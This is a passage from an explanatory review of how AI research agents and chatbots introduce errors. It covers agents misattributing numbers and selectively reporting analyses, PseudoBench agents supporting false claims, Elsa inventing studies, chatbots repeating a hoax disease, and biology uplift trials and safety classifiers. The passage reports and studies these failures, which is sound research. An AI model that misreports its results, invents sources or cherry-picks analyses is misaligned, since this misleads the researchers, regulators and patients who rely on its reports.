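Some errors enter only when the agent writes its report. In the Into the Unknown benchmark, nine agents wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent papers in computational chemistry, materials science, quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond fabrication* that people tend to describe such failures as invented results. The team traced individual numbers back to the agents' files to check whether that description was accurate.

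Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, of which 211 were results rather than settings or extraction errors. The files supported 158 of these as the paper described them. Another 47 were real values from the wrong place, and only 6 did not appear as results anywhere in the files. The sample deliberately included many easily traced numbers, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real but misattributed.

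For example, one paper stated that a method multiplied the number of operations in a quantum circuit by 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, the old method's score as the new method's, or the result of one run as the average of several. Consistent with these examples, the integrity judge often found that a paper did not match the code, such as a claim of ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, but almost never found results written directly into the code.

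An automatic checker could trace 76% of the numbers written by OpenAI's astra-6 and 63% of those written by its sol-5.6, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The true shares are higher, because the checker misses many sound numbers. All the projects ran on computers. A single-cell dataset, with thousands of genes in several conditions, contains many similar numbers that an agent could confuse, and laboratory work would add sample labels and handwritten records.

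### Can a reviewer spot the faults?

A misattributed number or a result selected from five attempts looks normal in a paper. Luo and colleagues tested how much seeing a project's logs and code helps to detect faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to say which had it, with a prompt that described what to look for. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

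When given all the files, the detector caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, it would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. The test may have been easier than real reviewing, because Luo and colleagues planted some faults by hand when the systems produced too few. The results show that the files contain evidence of the faults, but the test didn't measure how well human reviewers would find that evidence.

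Searching the files for a reported number is not enough either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them do appear somewhere in the files. Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value, and tests whether slightly different numbers would fit equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound, so the lack of a certificate does not prove that a result is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised nearly all the sound numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

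### When the request itself is unsound

*PseudoBench* (2026) asks agents to write a research paper supporting a pseudoscientific claim, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, whereas the experiments above all gave the agent a reasonable question to answer. Its 200 claims come from Wikipedia and a Chinese internet forum. Their categories cover physics, mathematics, engineering, earth science and mysticism, but not biology or chemistry. Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.4 and the other, Claude Code, on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents' average times to produce a paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes.

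The agent OpenClaw had the highest "resistance" score, 27.4%. An AI judge scored each paper on how professional it looked, how closely it kept to the false claim and how persuasive it was, and resistance is 100 minus the average of the three scores. A perfectly presented paper that refuted the claim would therefore reach only about 67%. Actual refusals were rarer than the resistance scores might suggest. No agent refused outright more than 4% of the time, and between 1.5% and 13.4% of the remaining papers rejected or reversed the claim.

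Much of this happened because the agents were instructed to support the claim. With a neutral prompt, the share of papers by the agent Codex that rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%. *PseudoBench* counts the other 51.5% as support for pseudoscience. That is too strict, because the measure recognises only the clearest rejections, and some of the papers in that 51.5% may have weakened the claim.

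The agents adhered more closely to false claims in physics, engineering and earth science than in mathematics or mysticism. One suggested reason is that a calculation can expose a mathematical error, whereas a false physical claim can be phrased in the language of real science and is harder to refute immediately. If so, false claims in biology and chemistry would probably be among the harder ones for agents to resist. An agent may also be less likely to question a researcher's honest mistake about a gene, which is far less obviously wrong than a claim about a perpetual motion machine.

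### Where errors enter between question and report

Take again the agent that studies how cold affects plants. An unsupported conclusion could arise at any of these steps:

1. **The question.** The biologist's request rests on a false premise, and the agent builds a case for it instead of objecting, as most agents did in PseudoBench when told to support a claim.
2. **The data and measures.** To save time the agent analyses only some of the plants, and the report does not mention it. Luo and colleagues found such omissions by reading the code.
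3. **The background facts.** An early literature search gives the gene the wrong function, and later steps build on it. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, correcting a false step like this often changed the final answer.
4. **The reading of the results.** A measurement contradicts the hypothesis and the agent carries on regardless, the habit that Ríos-García and colleagues observed. Or the agent gives the textbook answer for a familiar gene even though these plants differ, as in Zhang and Li's test with reversed data.
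5. **The selection.** The agent analyses the data in ten ways and reports the one with the largest effect, much as the scoring components in Luo and colleagues' test favoured good test scores. The report looks normal, and only the logs show the other nine.
6. **The explanation.** Chilled plants do contain more sugar, and the agent credits the gene, although its own table shows the sugar rising before the gene becomes active. Eulig's agents overlooked contradictions of this kind in their own data.
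7. **The write-up.** The agent copies the sugar level of the unchilled plants into the sentence about the chilled ones. The number is in the files, so a simple search would accept it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

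## Documented cases of false or incomplete claims reaching people

In those experiments, researchers planted the errors or went looking for them, so few people were at risk of believing them. In four cases from 2024 to 2026, AI output reached patients, journal readers, drug reviewers or the general public. The first case involves a disease that does not exist, and the last involves a discovery that seems to be real but may not have been new.

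### An invented eye disease

In 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it. She called it bixonimania and described it in preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them. The disease supposedly affected the eyes after computer use. She told Nature, in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), that she chose the name because it "sounded ridiculous". Any doctor would know that "mania" is a psychiatric term and wouldn't be used to name an eye condition.

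The preprints contained many other warnings. Their fictional lead author worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, and neither the university nor the city exists. The text also included a statement that the entire paper was made up. According to Mind Matters, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and credited the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding the work. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists the University of Fellowship of the Ring as another supposed funder.

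Chatbots began describing bixonimania as a real disease within weeks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. The second kind is more worrying because someone who only describes a symptom has not supplied the false premise.

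The speed suggests that the chatbots found the preprints through web search, because new text usually takes months to reach a model through training. If so, they took the disease from a worthless source instead of making it up, and left out the source's plain statement that the work was invented. A research agent that attaches a citation to every sentence could make the same mistake and still pass a citation check. Omar, a researcher who spoke to Nature, offers the partial explanation in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (2026) that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

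Three researchers at an Indian medical institute also cited the preprints about the disease as genuine sources in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The citation does not show whether the researchers found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search. Either way, they are unlikely to have read the preprints carefully, and the reviewers did not catch the mistake.

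One ethical objection to planting a falsehood like this is that people who asked a chatbot about their eyes had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and anyone who accepted the diagnosis might have put off seeing a doctor about a real problem. Osmanovic Thunström's precautions were the absurd name, the clues and the printed statement that the work was fake. These protected people who opened the preprints, but not people who saw only a chatbot's summary, who were at greater risk from the experiment.

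The test would have been hard to run any other way, though. Real diseases appear in genuine papers, so a correct answer about one does not show whether a model would also accept a worthless source. Giving the fake papers directly to the models would have kept the papers off the public web, but it would not have shown whether chatbots pick up such papers on their own.

Newer models have an easier task because Nature has explained the hoax and bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page. A model that now calls the disease fake may be repeating those pages, just as older models repeated the preprints, so a correct answer today is weak evidence that models have become better at judging sources. Testing whether they have would require inventing another disease, which would raise the same objection.

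### Bromide in place of table salt

A 60-year-old man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric illness and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes his case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

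The man was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For the next three months he instead used sodium bromide he had bought online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, a condition called bromism. Few doctors see bromism today, but BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that doctors once linked nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions to it.

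His physical examination was normal, but his blood tests were strange. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025) reproduces the values:

| Measure | Patient | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 126 mmol/L | 98 to 108 |
| Phosphate | below 1 mg/dL | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Bicarbonate | 36 mEq/L | lower than this |
| Anion gap | −21 mEq/L | usually a small positive number |

The anion gap is the sodium in the blood minus the chloride and bicarbonate. A gap of −21 implies a sodium level of about 141, which is normal, so the chloride reading was probably wrong. Many laboratory instruments count bromide as chloride, which would explain both the high chloride and the negative gap. It may also explain why Psychiatric Times (2025) describes the man's chloride as low, since the true level can be low when the instrument reads high.

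The doctors did not connect these results to bromism until they learned what he had been eating. In the meantime, they consulted poison control, and his worsening behaviour led to an involuntary psychiatric hold. Bromism is reversible, but diagnosis may take a long time when a patient cannot explain what he has taken.

The poisoning is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account, because the doctors never saw the original conversation. They do not know how he phrased the question, whether the answer included a warning, or whether he asked anything further. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer also included bromide, without a specific health warning. This makes his account plausible but cannot establish what he read, because the same model can answer the same question differently and earlier messages in a conversation affect later replies.

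It is also unclear whether ChatGPT said anything false. Sodium bromide could be a correct substitute for chloride in uses outside the diet, such as cleaning. If the answer didn't warn against eating it, it was incomplete, and that omission mattered far more than most factual errors would. A pharmacist would probably have asked what the substitute was for.

The man's own decisions also played a part. He already wanted to cut out chloride, and he ordered the chemical and kept taking it for three months. He might have found bromide through a search engine. The case report's title uses the phrase "influenced by", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

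OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which people should not use its services to diagnose or treat a health condition or rely on them as their only source of information. A spokesperson also said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt*. Such training would help more than the terms do, since users would see the warning as they read the answer.

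### Elsa at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. On 2 June 2025 it launched Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, nearly a month ahead of schedule (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). The agency wanted Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help staff review clinical trial plans.

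In early reviews, some staff said that Elsa answered regulatory questions accurately, while others noted that its training data ended in April 2024. At a conference later that month, officials said they had taken critical steps to keep Elsa from hallucinating as other AI tools do, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*.

On 23 July, CNN published accounts from six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's AI tool. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One employee said that it "hallucinates confidently" and that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable.

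Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents that reviewers need. Futurism reports that it could not reliably answer basic questions, such as how many times a company had applied for approval. When staff challenged an invented study, it responded with an apology and an instruction to verify its output. A second employee told CNN that this checking wasted a lot of time. Reviewers can expose an invented study fairly easily because a search for it finds nothing, but to catch a misrepresented one they have to open the study and compare it with the summary.

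The agency's reply differed from its statements in June. Jeremy Walsh, its head of AI, acknowledged the problem and told CNN that Elsa was no different from many other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that staff did not have to use AI tools, according to CNN Newsource (2025). Voluntary use does not protect reviewers who trust the tool from its errors.

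The evidence that Elsa invented studies comes from staff who saw it happen, and Walsh did not deny that it could. Their accounts are not evidence that an invented study ever affected a decision about a drug or harmed a patient. The employees described mistakes they had noticed, which are the least likely to do damage. An error could harm a patient, but only if a reviewer missed it, it bore on the drug's safety or benefit, and the later stages of review missed it too.

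The FDA has since released Elsa 2.0 and 3.0. These versions may invent fewer references if they use a newer model or have access to more documents, but their release alone does not show that they are more accurate. To show that, someone would have to check every study cited in a sample of Elsa's answers and publish the share that exist and match their descriptions. The FDA's guidance on AI evidence does not cover Elsa, because it applies to companies that submit evidence.

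### A CRISPR-like system and unpublished work in Copenhagen

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had searched a huge collection of genetic data for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on 20 of these for people to read, as Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes.

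The system that drew attention, which Anthropic named ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row, which stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target.

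ART resembles CRISPR in its layout, but nobody knows whether it does anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) stated from the start that the function was unknown. In the accompanying technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA when a virus infects Staphylococcus bacteria. The repeats are therefore active, but their purpose is unclear. The Anthropic team also wrote that they had not shown that the enzyme itself is active.

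The dispute is over how complete the story was and who deserves credit for the finding, not over a false claim. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times in September that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published the work. They had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the Times story, reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

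Mestre told CNN in October that the two groups had "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human guidance and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

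Anthropic responded that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Anthropic did not answer CNN's later request for comment.

Both accounts could be true, since Mestre's team may have seen the repeats first and Claude may have found them again independently. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, partly because outsiders cannot check a private notebook, and by that rule Anthropic has the stronger claim. But an agent can compare a finding only with work it can access, so a literature search can support the claim that nobody has published the finding, but not that nobody has noticed it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

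Anthropic's announcement said that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but the report's authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement's sentence may refer only to the search, but a reader would not guess from it that people directed the later analysis. The authors had also chosen reverse transcriptases as the family to search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

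Yoon and colleagues, however, report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and identifying the unusual repeats. This is good evidence that Claude found the pattern in the data, but something in its training could still have made it more likely to detect such patterns. An outside audit of the training data could test Anthropic's denial. Researchers could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team used Claude. If that model flagged the same repeats, the team's information was not needed to find them.

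Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the preprint, was more positive, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing". These views are compatible, since a pattern can deserve further work before anyone knows what it does.

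### From single cases to rates

A single invented study is enough to show that Elsa could hallucinate, whatever officials had said in June 2025. But these cases don't show how often harm happens, because nobody has both the number of people affected and the number who used the tool, which are needed to calculate the share of users affected.

The bromide case report is equally compatible with very different rates of such poisoning among people who use ChatGPT for health information. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* puts the number of these users at more than 40 million. The rate would be about 1 in 40 million if the Seattle patient is the only case, but about 1 in 40,000 if doctors recognise and publish only one case in a thousand. Doctors could easily miss other cases, because they would have to identify the bromide and also learn that the idea came from a chatbot.

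Cases can also make a problem look more common than it is. Journals publish reports of unusual patients, not of people who asked about salt and got sensible advice. Osmanovic Thunström designed the fake disease bixonimania to expose a weakness. The six people who spoke to CNN were a tiny fraction of the FDA's staff, and employees with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Press coverage of bixonimania also went too far. One headline said that ChatGPT had diagnosed it to "thousands", which outsiders could confirm only with access to users' conversations.

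The audit of consumer health tools by Jung and colleagues does have a known total of answers, because each product answered the same set of questions. But it counts faulty answers rather than people harmed. Some users ignore a bad answer, check it elsewhere or ask a doctor, while others misread a good one. To measure the effect on people, researchers have to compare AI users with similar people who do not use it.

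## Randomised trials of people working with AI answers

In a randomised trial, chance determines which participants get the AI. The groups with and without it should then be similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the AI users might be more motivated to begin with.

A trial also tests how well people work out what to ask, decide whether to believe the reply and act on it, whereas a benchmark gives the model a complete question. Researchers usually measure uplift, the gain from having AI, by comparison with people who have only the internet. If 10 in 100 people complete a task with the internet alone and 15 in 100 do so when they also have AI, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift can be negative if AI misleads people or wastes their time.

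### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

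Three of the trial's five tasks were core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that cannot multiply on its own. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). A one-sided test of whether the AI group did better gave a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

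Active Site gives the results for each task in its own summary, and they look better for AI.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The difference between the groups' success rates in growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded, against 62.5% of the control group (P = 0.025). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. These results are the trial's best evidence of uplift, but I would not rely on the second P value, because a two-sided test would roughly double it and excluding people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

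Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the results. The estimated gain on a typical task was a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (worse with AI) to 2.62. AI users also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had completed the step.

Nine successes in total are too few for a precise estimate, and one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time. The result is evidence against a very large gain from mid-2025 models, but it cannot distinguish a modest gain from none.

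### Wrong advice and falling trust

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the follow-up question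 that would expose it.

Only 12 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials for the DNA task finished it. In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the laboratory notebooks and AI transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that many participants had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not have worked, and 4 more chose an unsuitable method. Hands-on skill had at first seemed to be the obstacle because the trial's records listed 56 of the 60 as having ordered the right materials.

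That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them (41%) did, about twice the rate that the original count implied. Of the 48 who ordered materials and failed, 31 had made a mistake in a decision that needed no manual skill. Some of those mistakes came from participants' poor prompts, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The internet group did about as well at this task without AI advice, so the models' errors seem to have cancelled the help they could have given, without leaving users much worse off.

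### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of difficult questions and computing tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high.

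On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 0.277 and novices without it scored 0.051, while experts using the internet scored 0.222. The comparison may understate what experts can do, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one long task, the researchers had already given participants the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference (0.534 with AI, 0.582 without). Much of the gain on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information.

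On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who used AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the model scored 0.492 and the novices 0.253. About 83% of the AI users tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring to a model makes sense on a test where it is usually right, but is poor advice in general. Participants were overconfident with or without AI, but less so with it. When they stated 100% confidence, AI users averaged about 0.45 and the others about 0.35.

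The study was only partly randomised, despite the impression its headline figure gives. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Another 47 with scientific and programming experience did the computing tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. The models kept their safeguards, and 89.6% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble getting past them, though some may never have triggered one.

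A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also suggested a benefit from AI, this time in hands-on laboratory work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet-only group, although the attempts it describes add up to two.

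Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot does not show what either group could have done without that help. The researchers' observations are more useful. An earlier version of the set-up used a model with vision and speech, and its instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The model in the final version did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

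### Why the results differ

The two larger studies both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between their results. The pilot used an older model and still favoured AI. Sample size explains part of the disagreement, since Active Site's trial could easily have missed a modest gain. It probably does not explain all of it, because a 3.4-fold gain lies outside the trial's 95% interval for its main outcome (0.24 to 2.62).

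Physical skill is the obvious remaining candidate explanation, but it does not fully fit the results within Active Site's trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for people without training, even when AI gives them easier access to information. In the trial, however, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on touch and a trained eye. It did not help with the DNA task, even though that task began with a problem that a model could in principle solve from text alone.

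The type of task also matters. On a multiple-choice test, nothing more has to be done with the model's answer, and a wrong one loses a single mark. In the laboratory, a person has to turn the answer into materials, movements and timing, and one early mistake can spoil weeks of good work. A model that is usually right can therefore raise test scores a great deal but hardly change how many people complete a long procedure.

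### Members of the public with medical questions

People can also fail when they use a model that can answer correctly on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

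The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, and 43% of those choices were right overall.

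The transcripts make it possible to see roughly where the right answer was lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | about 69% |
| Person's final answer | below 34.5% |

Accuracy first dropped during the conversations between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The models also misread what people wrote, sometimes focusing on a detail that had little to do with the case.

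The models and the users share responsibility for the second drop, even though the right condition had appeared on the screen. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. People without medical training could not tell which suggestions were correct. Two participants seem to have relied on tone, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

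Some errors came from the models alone. Even when given the full scenario, they recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI system playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Developers therefore cannot rely on such simulations in place of trials with people. The trial is limited in that its participants were not ill or frightened and its models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better alone, but the trial does not show whether their users would too.

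### Do errors protect against misuse?

If wrong answers hold back honest novices, they should hold back malicious ones too. Active Site's trial gives this argument some support. Its participants used leading models without safety classifiers, and about half of those who ordered materials for the DNA task still ended up with a combination or a method that could not work.

The support is weaker than it looks, because the internet group failed just as often. Most people failed because the work was difficult. The models' errors may have kept AI from making it easier, but they did not add another obstacle. Participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, so someone with more time or a knowledgeable friend would find the work easier. In other ways, participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the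 work into separate tasks.

Errors are also a barrier that developers are working to remove. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written prompts. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, as among the 29 who did choose correctly, about 25 of the 77 AI users would have finished the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better at lab work. The other core tasks would still have stopped many of them. Even so, better advice could change the result without any improvement in manual skill.

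People also learn from a failed experiment that something was wrong, and someone with training may spot the error before starting. Inexperienced people working alone are the least able to recover from a wrong answer, and they include many of the patients and students whom developers want to help. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless suggest that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals.

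How much uplift would matter for public safety is a matter of judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would accompany a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They expected risk to rise proportionally less than laboratory success, presumably because an attack also requires intent, materials and other things.

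### Trained scientists and newer models

All of these laboratory results come from novices. Trained scientists may respond differently, because they can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and carry out good ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In planning exercises that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates did much better with AI than with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained scientists.

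Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, gives some of the reasons in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Righetti also thinks that trials may understate what AI can do, because participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their experiment. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can still be trusted.

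Evidence on late-2026 models is only starting to appear. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first openly downloadable model, describes a small trial in which novices planned laboratory work but did not carry it out. The trial found no material uplift, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A small study of planning cannot rule out a moderate gain or show how novices would perform in the laboratory. Reflection AI is running laboratory trials.

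## Refusals, classifiers and vetted access

A model's mistakes don't reliably prevent misuse, so companies have added safeguards. They train models to decline some requests, run separate classifiers that detect restricted subjects, and limit the fullest biology capabilities to users they have vetted. Each safeguard sometimes blocks people with good reasons for asking.

### Refusal training and safety classifiers

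In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. They also have to include harmless requests that look similar, or the model may learn to decline anything that mentions a virus. A model trained this way can consider the whole conversation and offer something safer, such as general background instead of a procedure. But its decision to refuse comes from the same learned patterns as the rest of its text, so two researchers who ask the same question in different words may get different responses.

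A safety classifier is separate from the model that writes the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the one that guards Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for which biology requests the classifier should catch and which it should let through. They build training examples from these rules, train the classifier on them and test it. The classifier then checks users' requests and the model's outputs. Because the classifier is separate, Anthropic could rewrite its rules and retrain it within weeks, without releasing a new version of the main model.

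The rules are hard to write because so much of biology is dual use. To develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug chemist and a poisoner might ask how those parts work in exactly the same words. Makers of live vaccines likewise have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

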